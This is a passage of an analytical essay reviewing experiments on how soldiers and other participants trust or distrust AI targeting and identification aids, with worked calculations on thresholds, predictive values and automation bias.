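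The sizes of the errors are much less likely to carry over to reconnaissance. The radiologists' software was better than most of them at reading X-rays, but nobody has shown that a machine is better than a soldier at judging whether strangers are hostile. He may be like the people identifying birds, who did better with help from software that was less accurate than they were. Or he may be better at only some parts of the judgement. The software may well be better at finding a rifle in infrared video, while he is better at knowing who carries one.

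Mistakes also have different consequences in the two settings. From the radiologists' decisions, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a false alarm was typically half as bad as a missed condition. By the earlier formula for p*, follow-up is then worthwhile when the chance of the condition is above 33 percent. The soldier's threshold for a strike was 95 percent, so double counting is most dangerous to the men on the trail when the estimates are already high. Suppose half of all groups are hostile, and both he and the software put the chance at 85 percent after watching the same video. If he treats the two estimates as independent, he gets 97 percent and calls the strike without any new evidence.

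With the radiologists' weights, he would get only 88 percent and hold fire, because giving the machine's estimate too little weight partly offsets their double counting. So an army that taught soldiers to give the score more weight, without teaching them about the overlap, could make wrongful strikes more likely.

Hiding the middle scores, where the radiologists did worst, would not fully solve this. A soldier who knew the rule could infer from a blank screen that the score was in the middle. The tablet could instead combine his own estimate with the score, much as Kerrigan and his co-authors do with verdicts, if it also corrected for mistakes that he and the software share. Agarwal and colleagues warn that people might then answer strategically. A soldier who expected the tablet to lower his estimate might report 95 percent when he believed 80.

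It might be safer to ask him only for what the video can't show, such as whether it is market day. That question has a factual answer, and his reply would overlap much less with the score than his judgment of three men he has just watched on the same screen.

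## Does telling soldiers how reliable the machine is improve their decisions?

It can, but much depends on which reliability figure they get, and sometimes it doesn't help. The radiologists underused their software's percentages although they had studied its accuracy beforehand, and Bryant and Smith's players did worse with a delayed map even when they knew about the delay.

Most military experiments on this question use a simpler machine than the one on the soldier's tablet, an identification aid for riflemen and gunners that can recognise only friendly forces.

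### Why "unknown" doesn't mean "enemy"

*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), the closing report of a Canadian defence research project, describes the infantry version. A device on the rifle sends a laser signal towards the target. A working transponder on the target's helmet decodes the signal and replies, which tells the rifleman that he is aiming at a friend. Everyone else, including herders and friends with broken transponders, shows up as "unknown".

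The share of unknowns who are enemies depends on who else is in the area. If an exercise has 50 enemies and 50 friends, and one friend in five has a faulty transponder, 60 people don't reply, and 50 of them, or 83 percent, are enemies. If the soldier's valley has 100 groups, of which 5 are hostile, 5 are friendly patrols and 90 are farmers and herders without transponders, the same fault rate means 96 groups don't reply, and only 5 percent of those are hostile. A soldier who had learned in the exercise to shoot at unknowns would mostly kill farmers and herders in the valley.

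A single reliability figure for the aid would therefore not show the soldier how far to trust each answer, which is what he most needs to know. "Friend" may be correct every time, but he can infer almost nothing from "unknown" without a local count.

In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), a Virginia Tech study, twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition from rifles fitted with an identification aid that was either 100 or 60 percent reliable. They wore goggles that let through different amounts of light. The aid's reliability affected how many friendly targets they engaged, and the size of the effect depended on how well they could see. Reliability had no significant effect on how many threats they missed, though twelve soldiers are too few to rule one out. This pattern fits how the device works, because a missing reply can cause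 a soldier to mistake a friend for an enemy but doesn't make enemies harder to identify.

### Telling people what the aid is worth

Dzindolet and colleagues studied misuse (relying on an aid too much) and disuse (relying on it too little) together in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001). They had 91 students judge 226 slides with or without an automated aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time.

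*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) describes a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and three colleagues. Participants looked at 200 pictures of military terrain and, with help from an aid, indicated whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Afterwards, the researchers told half of them how many errors the aid had made, and those participants rated it more favourably than the others did. But a better opinion of an aid doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions, and someone who overrates a poor aid needs information that lowers his opinion of it.

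Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested the effect of disclosing reliability with a simulated version of the rifle aid, which participants used to tell friend from foe. A "friendly" reply was always correct, but an "unknown" could be friendly, hostile or neutral. The researchers told half the participants what share of unknowns really were enemies (the aid's predictive value). According to Bryant, participants had trouble estimating the aid's reliability themselves, and the informed group trusted and used the aid more appropriately.

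"Appropriately" needs a yardstick, and the Canadian project worked one out from signal detection theory. Let v be the share of unknowns who are enemies, and let W and M be the costs of a wrongful shot and a missed enemy, as before. The best rule for an unknown is to shoot when

likelihood ratio of what the player sees > (W / M) × (1 − v) / v

Suppose the two mistakes are equally bad. If v is 83 percent, the player should shoot unless the figure's appearance is at least five times as typical of a friend as of an enemy. If v is 67 percent, he should hold fire if it is at least twice as typical of a friend. A player who ignores the aid will be equally ready to shoot in both cases, and one who takes "unknown" to mean "enemy" will shoot every time. The researchers compared each player's readiness to shoot with the calculated optimum, which showed whether he relied on the aid too much or too little.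 The measure averages over many targets, so it can't show whether any particular shot was sensible.

Participants who believed that the aid was accurate tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but the link between belief and reliance was weak. In a second experiment, changing how the aid was activated and what form its feedback took affected how much participants trusted it but generally not how much they relied on it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing whether people rely on the aid.

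In later Canadian work, researchers also told soldiers which way the aid's mistakes tended to go. Motherboard's *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot* describes a study in which soldiers were told beforehand how reliable the system was, usually between 50 and 100 percent, and how likely it was to detect a soldier as opposed to a civilian. Justin Hollands, one of the researchers, told Motherboard that detection was much better with the system than without it, whatever its bias. He also said that people who knew about the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. That may not be an improvement. If a system calls too many people soldiers, its "soldier" label is weaker evidence, and a person who knows this should need stronger visual evidence before accepting it.

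### Putting the figure into the reply

A rifleman who hears a reliability figure in a briefing may struggle to remember it under fire. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) put the figure on the display instead. They compared four versions, which showed the predictive value as either a pie chart or a random mesh (a pattern that degraded as reliability fell), and either as part of the aid's identification signal or separate from it.

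Participants told the two sides apart better with the mesh and relied on the aid more appropriately with the combined display. Both results are plausible, since a person who sees a crisp "unknown" in one place and a small warning in another can easily notice only the "unknown". The study compared ways of showing reliability, so we can't tell from it alone how much better either display is than a plain one.

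The soldier's tablet already shows the warning and the 59 percent together, but it doesn't show how reliable the 59 percent is. A mesh that grew coarser when the software had few similar groups in its records could show him this, and he might then put more effort into a second look.

### Which figure should he get?

For years, researchers had reached conflicting results about the effect of disclosing an aid's reliability. Du and colleagues at the University of Michigan noticed that these researchers had disclosed different measures. Some told people how often the aid was right overall, some gave predictive values, and some gave hit rates.

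The studies they reviewed mostly fit that explanation. In 2016, Walliser and colleagues found that people controlling four drones used target recognition software more sensibly and did better when told how often it was right overall. Wang's participants, who were told a predictive value, also benefited. In 2004, Bagheri and Jamieson told people only that the aid's hit rate was "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%", and saw no benefit when they compared the results with those of an earlier study. One experiment, by Fletcher and colleagues (2017), doesn't fit. They drew rings on a simulated sonar display to show how likely each return was to be a target, which is a predictive value, but participants got no better at distinguishing targets from noise.

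For a direct comparison, Du and colleagues analysed results from 60 students who each did two tasks at once. In every ten-second trial, the student used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair. A separate screen showed four drone photographs, one of which might contain a person. Any person counted as a threat. An automated detector announced "Danger" or stayed silent. The student could rely on the detector or switch screens to check the photographs, which meant neglecting the circle. Each trial was worth up to ten points for tracking and five for detection.

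Each student completed 50 trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a better one. Each set included 15 threats. The less reliable detector found 13 of them and raised 11 false alarms, while the better one found 14 and raised 4. One group learned how often the detector was right overall, another learned its predictive values, and a third learned its hit rate and the share of scenes without a threat in which it raised no alarm. Before starting, each student had to work through an example and correctly calculate the type of figure their group would be given.

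| What students were told | Figures, less reliable detector | Figures, better detector | Silences accepted unchecked, less reliable / better | Total score out of 15, less reliable / better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 90% | 47% / 80% | 10.58 / 12.15 |
| Predictive values | 54% of alarms true, 92% of silences true | 78% and 97% | 84% / 91% | 10.97 / 12.22 |
| Hit rate and correct silences | 87% of threats found, 69% of empty scenes passed | 93% and 89% | 38% / 60% | 9.93 / 11.38 |

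Students who knew the hit rate scored significantly lower than the other two groups. They checked more of the scenes where the machine gave no alert, and their tracking suffered. People can judge how safe it is to ignore a silence if they know that 92 percent of silences are correct, but not if they know only that the hit rate is 87 percent.

However, the kind of figure made no significant difference to detection or trust. Students were right in 84 to 86 percent of trials with the less reliable detector and in 90 or 91 percent with the more reliable one, whatever they had been told. The better figures mostly helped them decide when to stop looking at the photographs and return to tracking. A reconnaissance soldier, who also has flanks to watch and a platoon to warn, would benefit from that even if it didn't help identify the three men correctly.

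There was also no group that was told nothing, so the experiment can't show whether predictive values helped or hit rates did harm.

Du and colleagues judge the students against a questionable standard. They argue that if 92 percent of silences are true, the best strategy is to accept 92 percent of them and check the rest. But a student can't know which silences are false, so the best strategy is to check every silence if a check is expected to save more points than it loses in tracking, and otherwise to check none. With the less reliable detector, there was a threat worth at most five points in 2 of the 26 silences, so a check could save about 0.38 points on average and was worth making only if it lost fewer points than that in tracking.

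The same mistake makes the students' response to alarms look worse than it was. With the less reliable detector, 11 of 24 alarms were false, and reporting a false alarm scored no detection points. A check could therefore save up to 2.3 points on average, minus any points lost on speed and tracking. Du and colleagues conclude that students checked alarms far too often, partly because they found tracking boring, but the students may have been right to check. A soldier told that 59 percent of such alerts are true also shouldn't investigate 59 out of 100 and leave the rest unchecked. If one group with that score is worth a closer look, all of them are, unless he knows something else that distinguishes them.

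Predictive values change with the base rate, which was 30 percent in the experiment, but overall accuracy may barely change. If the better detector worked equally well where 5 percent of groups are hostile, the share of its alarms that were true would fall from 78 to 30 percent, while its overall accuracy would fall only from 90 to 89 percent. So although overall accuracy helped the students nearly as much as predictive values did, it would badly mislead a soldier where enemies are rare. A predictive value printed in a manual would also mislead him unless someone kept it up to date.

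The Michigan result is a reason to give soldiers a calibrated threat-likelihood score in the form "59 of every 100 groups with this score in this valley were hostile", and to report hit rates only to the people who choose between products.

### Percentages, bars and dots

Even the right figure may not help if people misread it. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) reviews the evidence on displaying uncertainty and adds a new experiment. Even experts often misunderstand error bars. People tend to understand "1 out of 10" better than "10 percent", particularly if they aren't comfortable with numbers, and rows of countable icons have worked well for showing medical risks. Another promising format is the hypothetical outcome plot, an animation in which each frame shows one possible result, so viewers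 can sense the uncertainty from how much the picture moves.

Gardony had already tested simpler markings at the US Army's Soldier Center. For *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, published in 2022, Gardony, Okano and colleagues put soldiers in virtual reality headsets and analysed the results of 40 of them. Each soldier guarded an entry point while a figure in camouflage walked towards him among civilians. He had to shoot the figure if it wore the enemy pattern and let it pass if it wore the friendly one. Some figures wore a blend of the two, in the hardest case 51 percent of one and 49 percent of the other. He also had to report a civilian if one appeared at a window.

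The figure was unmarked in one block of trials, surrounded by a yellow box in another, and given a soft yellow glow in a third. The markings also appeared on about a third of the civilians, and soldiers knew the technology made such mistakes. Neither marking clearly changed how often they mistook friend for enemy or the reverse. This isn't surprising, because the markings showed where a person was but not whose side he was on. Designers hoped the glow could one day show the software's confidence, but soldiers found it more frustrating than no marking, and the more frustrated they were, the more mistakes they made.

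The 2024 experiment added the missing information. Gardony and colleagues tested 36 soldiers and analysed data from 29, excluding those who felt unwell, performed very badly or seemed drowsy. Each soldier used three displays: a plain box, a box with a bar that filled as the estimated threat rose, and a box with a row of ten dots that filled in the same way. The scale ran from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy", and the display changed ten times a second. As the figure came closer, the estimate became more accurate and less uncertain. The researchers expected both the bar and the dots to reduce errors, and the dots to reduce them most.

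They found little evidence that either did. Soldiers' accuracy depended instead on how well they could see the pattern and how clear it was. They misjudged 40 percent of figures that appeared 75 metres away and 30 percent of those at 50 metres. They misjudged 27 percent of figures in an unmixed pattern and 48 percent of those in the most even blend, which is hardly better than guessing.

This result is only weak evidence against showing frequencies. A natural frequency describes a set of cases that the reader can picture, such as "of 140 groups flagged in this valley, 45 were hostile". A row with six of its ten dots filled doesn't show what is being counted, so it is really a bar divided into steps. The software also rounded to the nearest ten, so 59 and 64 percent would both appear as six dots, and any score of 95 or more would fill the row. With a strike threshold of 95 percent, a group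 with one chance in twenty of being harmless would look the same as a certain enemy. The bar display avoids the rounding, but few people could tell 93 percent from 96 by eye. A printed number would be better for comparing a score with a threshold, even if dots give a quicker impression.

### Did the soldiers come to trust the score?

Although the scores didn't clearly change the overall error rate, they seemed to change which mistakes soldiers made. With a plain box, soldiers facing an unmixed pattern were cautious about calling a figure an enemy and were usually right when they did. With either score, this caution disappeared for figures that appeared far away. Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the score more when they couldn't see well, and so departed from their trained habit of avoiding friendly fire.

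The paper gives the share of calls that were wrong. Half the figures were enemies if the mix was the same as in 2022, and the paper describes the procedure as identical. From that it is possible to work out roughly how often soldiers called each side "enemy":

| Display, distant figures in an unmixed pattern | "Enemy" calls that were wrong | "Friendly" calls that were wrong | Friends called "enemy" (reconstructed) | Enemies called "enemy" (reconstructed) |
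|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box only | 18% | 38% | 10% | 45% |
| Box and bar | 39% | 39% | 39% | 61% |
| Box and dots | 33% | 37% | 29% | 58% |

The reconstruction is approximate but seems sound. The same calculation for all figures in an unmixed pattern implies that soldiers answered "enemy" 36 percent of the time, close to the 34 percent the paper reports.

If these figures are right, the bar led soldiers to shoot at 16 more of every hundred enemies and 29 more of every hundred friends. That would be an improvement only if missing an enemy were nearly twice as bad as shooting a friend. The earlier example of the soldier on the trail treated a wrongful strike as 20 times as bad as a missed enemy. At that ratio, the expected loss would be about three times as high with the bar as with the box alone.

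One possible explanation is that soldiers trusted an unreliable score and repeated its mistakes. They took 3.3 seconds on average to answer, so many of them probably saw the estimate at an early stage, when it was least accurate. The extra display might instead have distracted them from the uniform, or a scale running from "friendly" to "enemy" might have led them to treat the two mistakes as equally bad. Any of the three would lead to more wrong "enemy" calls. The paper doesn't report a trust rating, or how often soldiers' answers agreed with the score they were looking at, which would show whether they followed it.

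Soldiers had the most reason to trust the machine on the most evenly blended patterns, where they could learn almost nothing by looking. A useful score should have brought errors on these patterns well below half, but they averaged 48 percent, with little sign that the display mattered. Either soldiers didn't follow the score when they needed it most, or the score was no better than they were at reading an even blend. The paper doesn't report the score's accuracy, so it's unclear which explanation is right.

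The caution also may not have disappeared. For distant figures with the box alone, "enemy" calls were wrong 19 percentage points less often than "friendly" calls, but the 95 percent interval runs from 36 points less often to 1 point more often, so it includes no difference. With the bar, the gap was zero, give or take about 19 points. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the gap changed by 19 points, give or take roughly 26, so the change could be due to chance.

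The 18 percent is based on a small number of "enemy" calls. If the trials followed the 2022 plan, each soldier saw only four distant figures in an unmixed pattern with each display. That would give about 30 "enemy" calls, five or six of them wrong.

The paper's table also contains at least one misprint. It gives 39 percent for wrong "enemy" calls with the bar, but the interval beside it, 1 to 22 percent, excludes that estimate. The same interval appears in the row for nearby figures with the plain box, so it was probably copied from there. The gap of zero between the two kinds of call supports the 39 percent. But a reader can't tell from the table how precise that figure is, and the argument about lost caution depends on it more than on any other.

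The caution was not a fixed habit either. In 2022, Gardony and colleagues found that soldiers called 58 percent of all figures enemies, and that with blended patterns they mistook friends for enemies more often than the reverse. They were more careful about calling a figure an enemy only when the pattern was unmixed. If training had taught them to avoid friendly fire when in doubt, they should have shown that caution with the blended patterns.

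The two experiments together suggest that taking more time may help soldiers more than the choice between a bar and dots. In 2022, soldiers took an average of 15.7 seconds to decide and were wrong about 6.6 percent of figures in an unmixed pattern. To encourage quick decisions in 2024, the researchers added points and a small risk that a trial would end early. Soldiers then answered in 3.3 seconds and were wrong about 27 percent. Other details changed too, including the distances, but no display in either study made nearly as large a difference. The soldier with the tablet has several minutes before the three men arrive, and a screen that prompted him to use that time might improve his accuracy more than a better display of the 59 percent.

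## Do soldiers trust such advice too much or too little?

Four recent experiments on identifying or attacking targets seem to have conflicting results. US cadets seldom followed a machine's wrong advice. Australian trainee officers decided about equally well with and without a machine's labels, and Israeli military personnel preferred to act on advice from a human intelligence officer. But students and online volunteers usually deferred to a robot when it contradicted them, even though its answers were guesses.

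Whether people trust advice too much depends on how good the advice is. In every study except the Israeli one, the machine was right about half the time, which is no better than chance when there are only two possible answers. Such experiments can reveal automation bias but not algorithm aversion, because people who could do better than chance were right to ignore the machine, even though nobody had told them how poor it was.

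### Talked out of the right answer

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians. The researchers took the civilians from an earlier survey in nine countries, keeping only those who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary by checking the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

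After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer, usually received advice from an AI program or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. In the five easier rounds, all three features were at least partly visible, so participants could check the advice against the picture.

In those easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. These are shares of all the easy trials with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was correct. The researchers' statistical model estimates that when the advice was wrong, cadets switched to it in 8.3 percent of trials and civilians in 18.2 percent.

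These figures understate the effect, because some participants had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI suggested it. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and civilians 52 percent. If they did about as well in the easy rounds, wrong advice led cadets to abandon a right answer about one time in ten, and civilians about one time in three.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants could check a robot's advice only against their memory. They were reminded at the start that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, a participant saw eight grey pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One of the places then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at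 random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

The first experiment had 135 participants from a university, and the second had 423 online. Their first answers were right 72 percent of the time in the first experiment and 65 percent in the second. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58 and 67 percent of their answers, and accuracy in those trials fell to 54 and 41 percent. Whether the robot looked human made little difference. In the second experiment, people reversed their answers 65 to 69 percent of the time with all three versions, including one that was a machine with a camera and a text box.

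The figures for the first experiment imply that people gave up about 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones, so they kept some ability to tell the two apart. Holbrook and colleagues report the same tendency in the second experiment, but their numbers are inconsistent with it. Accuracy fell below about 45 percent, the lowest it could have gone if people had given up right answers less readily than wrong ones.

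Changing an answer could be reasonable. If two observers disagree and make their mistakes independently, the more accurate one is more likely to be right. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9, so switching was consistent with what they believed.

Twelve trials were too few for participants to work out from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty, though Holbrook and colleagues suggest that they might have. A robot that was right 90 percent of the time would disagree with a person who was right 72 percent of the time in about four trials out of 12. This robot disagreed in about six, but the more accurate robot would also disagree in six or more trials in about one in six sets of 12. The participants' mistake was to assume that the robot was better than they were when nobody had shown them that it was.

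### Counting refusals

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, and civilians in 45.1 percent. The counts behind these percentages don't support their conclusion that both groups were much more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias.

The cadets' 44.4 percent is 229 out of 516 trials. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice. That implies about 524 easy trials with AI advice, so the 516 must be all of them. The advice was correct in about half, or roughly 258. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. A cadet who was already right couldn't do that, so if the AI agreed with him and he kept his answer, he apparently counted as having rejected good advice.

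If all 229 had been real refusals, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in at least 229 of those 258 trials, or 89 percent. That is hard to believe, because they got 77 percent of the practice rounds right.

The same practice scores allow a rough estimate of how many refusals were real. If cadets were right at first in 77 percent of the 258 trials, the AI was agreeing with them in about 199. In the remaining 60 or so, the AI was right and the cadet was wrong, and cadets refused the advice in about 30 of these. The same calculation for civilians gives about 300 refusals out of 380. Cadets would then have accepted a useful correction about half the time and civilians about a fifth of the time, a difference that is not visible in the nearly identical figures of 44 and 45 percent.

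This estimate is fragile. The number of trials with correct advice could easily have been ten higher or lower, and the difference between the groups would disappear if both had been right about 65 percent of the time in the easy rounds. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The measure also counts people whom the AI never contradicted.

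The finding that cadets were less easily misled is better supported. In a model that adjusted for practice scores, background in AI, attitudes to AI, age and sex, a cadet's odds of following wrong advice were about 60 percent lower than a civilian's. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training, including its teaching about AI, may be the reason, but background in AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets also changed their answers a little over half as often as civilians when the advice came from a human analyst, so they may have been surer of what they had seen. The samples also differ because the civilians took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and most were not American. The civilians' practice score of 52 percent is close to guessing, which suggests that many of them hadn't understood the task or weren't trying.

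The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers told them the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when they were told it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to the description, but it didn't reflect the adviser's accuracy, because the researchers made both versions right about half the time.

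### Labels that changed nothing measurable

The Australian trainees had a job much closer to that of the soldier with the tablet. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 of them to use a remotely controlled gun to protect a reconnaissance party 500 metres from their shelter. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds on a computer and clicked the mouse to shoot. In half the clips, a stranger came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the others, a stranger carrying a gun or a phone walked past a member of the party. A third of the clips had correct labels like those a recognition program produces, a third had wrong ones and a third had none.

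The first 54 trainees saw clear video. The labels made no significant difference to their decisions, so the researchers darkened and blurred the clips and repeated the experiment with another 27. Again they found no significant effect.

| Video | Right decisions with correct labels | With no labels | With wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

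These percentages come from the team's longer report, by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues. The report describes them as covering only the cabin clips, but they almost certainly cover both kinds, because they average exactly to its totals for all the clips.

An effect too small to reach statistical significance in 81 people can still matter on a battlefield. The published coefficients and standard errors allow a rough estimate of how large the effect could be, assuming each kind of label appeared equally often. For the cabin clips in clear video, replacing a wrong label with a correct one multiplied the odds of a right decision by 1.15 (95 percent interval about 0.6 to 2.3). If trainees were right 75 percent of the time with wrong labels, their accuracy with correct labels could have been anywhere from 63 to 88 percent. In blurred video, the range is 45 to 86 percent. The experiment therefore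 gives little reason to think that labels are harmless or useless, especially when the picture is poor.

The report also converts its coefficients into probabilities, but the conversion for labels appears to contain a mistake. It estimates that correct labels raise the share of right decisions from 87 to 90 percent when blurred video shows a man in uniform with a rifle. The model uses two numbers to represent the kind of label, and the calculation seems to have changed only one of them. When both are changed, the share falls from 87 to 84 percent. The standard errors are too large for either the rise or the fall to mean much.

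The trainees made enough mistakes that help would have been useful. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that in clear video trainees decided correctly 96 percent of the time when they should have held fire and 69 percent of the time when they should have shot, and infer that trainees hesitated to shoot. But their own model estimates that trainees decided correctly 94 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle and only 32 percent of the time when he had a camera, which means that they shot most of the people with cameras.

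These figures can be reconciled if 96 percent of the decisions to hold fire and 69 percent of the decisions to shoot were right. In that case, the report mislabels predictive values as hit rates. If half the clips showed a threat, as the design implies, the trainees shot about 94 percent of the threats and 42 percent of the harmless people, or 90 and 53 percent in blurred video. So they were quick to shoot, which mainly endangered people with cameras.

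The researchers chose a camera with an unusual shape because soldiers and software both meet unfamiliar objects in war. A good label would have helped most in the clips with the camera. With the rifle, trainees were already right more than nine times in ten, so a label could hardly improve their decisions. The published model averages the effect of labels over the rifle and the camera, so it would understate an improvement that appeared only with the camera.

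Trainees also remained confident when they were wrong. Dobos and colleagues think it likely that they ignored the labels because they thought they could see for themselves. The trainees had also heard in the briefing that labels could be wrong, and many said they stopped trusting the software after its first visible mistake. This was reasonable when half the labels were wrong. But if only one label in 20 were wrong, a trainee who saw that mistake early would ignore the correct labels that followed.

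### A machine's word and an officer's

The Israeli experiments test whether people respond differently to the same kind of information when it comes from a machine. *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026) describes two experiments that tested a close copy of an AI system used in military targeting with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The University of Haifa's project outline, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, says participants would assess target intelligence from either AI or human analysts.

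*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross that found no evidence of automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property near the target. Shereshevsky notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

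The researchers call the preference for human officers algorithmic aversion, and many people would expect it to grow as more lives are at risk. But a wider gap doesn't show that people trusted the machine less when more civilians were in danger. The formula for p*, the chance of hostility above which a strike is the better choice, can explain it without any change in trust. If a strike also does harm C to bystanders, whoever the target turns out to be, the threshold becomes

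p* = (W + C) / (W + M)

where W is the cost of a wrongful strike and M the cost of a missed enemy. With W at 20 and M at 1, as before, harm to bystanders that is half as bad as missing the enemy raises the threshold from 95.2 to 97.6 percent. Now suppose a report from a colleague makes an officer 98 percent sure of the target, and the same report from a machine makes him 96 percent sure. He will approve both strikes when there are no bystanders, but only the colleague's when there are. His trust in the machine is the same in both cases, and the higher threshold has turned a difference of two points into a different decision.

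It is also unclear whether the preference was a mistake. If human officers are more accurate than the machine, or can answer questions about their sources, it makes sense to approve more of the strikes they recommend. The comparison showed no automation bias in the sense that people didn't defer to the machine more than to a human, but they could still have approved too many strikes from both. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's post also suggested that people may behave differently when they know researchers are studying them.

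In two American studies, cadets changed their answers about equally often for machine and human advisers. Kahn's study compared an AI with a human analyst. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then faced a fictional war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. After the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 49 percent of those with a robot and 48 percent of those with a human changed their choice.

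With only 41 cadets in one group and 21 in the other, the true difference could be about 26 points either way. Every cadet received advice, so there was no comparison group to show how many would have changed their minds on a second look without it. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice changed it again. About half of these cadets changed their choice on a question with no answer they could check, so military people don't always resist advice.

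None of these studies contradicts the Israeli result, because the tasks were so different. Nobody near the target was at risk in Kahn's aircraft task, and Tossell's cadets had already worked with their robot for months. The Israeli participants were deciding whether to approve an attack. A person who has to justify an attack may care more about who supplied the information than someone answering a quiz would.

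### What an explanation adds

Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information eliminated the gap between human and machine in the Israeli study. According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features, which show how a system reached a recommendation, reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. The commenter who summarised the paper's figures on Schneier on Security describes these features as three pieces of source data for each strike.

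It makes sense that such details would make the source matter less. An officer who sees only "recommended target" has to rely on his opinion of whoever recommended it. If he also sees an intercepted call and two sightings, he can judge that evidence, which would be the same if a human analyst had sent it.

However, a smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement. Suppose officers approve 60 percent of the machine's good recommendations and 60 percent of its bad ones. If an explanation raises both figures to 80 percent, trust has increased, but more bad strikes go ahead. If it raises the first figure to 80 percent and lowers the second to 40, officers have become better at telling good recommendations from bad. If the machine is right half the time, overall approval stays at 60 percent, so a measure of general trust would miss this improvement. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers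 have to present it with both right and wrong recommendations and compare the approval rates.

Explanations of a machine's output can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, particularly among people who know little about AI, according to Kahn and colleagues' summary of a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti on reducing automation bias. They report that the best designs prompt people to question the output and verify it independently.

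An explanation is useful to the soldier with three men ahead of him only if he can check it. If the tablet displays "leading man carries a rifle" beside its 59 percent, along with the frame that shows the rifle, he can look for himself and may see a hoe. If it displays "movement resembles earlier attacks", he can't check anything, and the explanation may only make the number more persuasive. Even the picture of the rifle could mislead him if he took it for proof that the men were hostile.

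An explanation can also keep a soldier from counting evidence twice, for example by showing that the score already includes the men's clothes. A plain list of inputs might do this better than a fluent account of the software's reasoning.

### Why the results differ

The four experiments vary in several ways at once:

| Study | Participants | Could they check the advice? | What they heard about the machine | When the advice came |
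|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets, 702 young civilians | Yes, in the easier rounds | It was well tested, or still being tested | After a first answer |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Largely, but less so in blurred video | Its labels could be wrong | Together with the video |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Better when they had more detail | It was an AI system | Before they judged the strike |
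| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 people from a university, 423 online | No | It could be wrong | After a first answer |

Whether people could check the advice probably matters most. Suppose a participant is 95 percent sure of his answer because he can see the aircraft's wings, and he believes the machine is right 80 percent of the time. If the machine gives a different answer, the odds that he is right are 19 × 0.2 / 0.8, or 4.75 to 1, so he should still be 83 percent sure and keep his answer. Another participant, trying to remember a symbol he saw for two thirds of a second, is only 60 percent sure. If he also believes the machine is right 80 percent of the time, his odds fall to 1.5 × 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.375 to 1, which is a 27 percent chance of being right, so he should switch. An observer would conclude that the first participant trusts the machine too little and the second too much, although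 both trust it equally.

Holbrook's results fit this account. In the first experiment, people who kept their answer had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it. Blurring the Australian video should have had a similar effect, and the trainees felt that it did. They said that correct labels had helped in 38 percent of their responses to blurred video, compared with 29 percent for clear video. Their decisions didn't show this effect, but 27 people were too few to rule it out. Gardony's soldiers may also have relied more on a score for figures they could hardly see, though that result could be due to chance.

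The kind of participant explains less of the difference between studies. In Kahn's study, cadets and civilians did the same task, and the civilians were about twice as likely to follow wrong advice. But those civilians kept their right answers more often than Holbrook's participants did, and about half of Tossell's cadets changed their minds when there was nothing to check.

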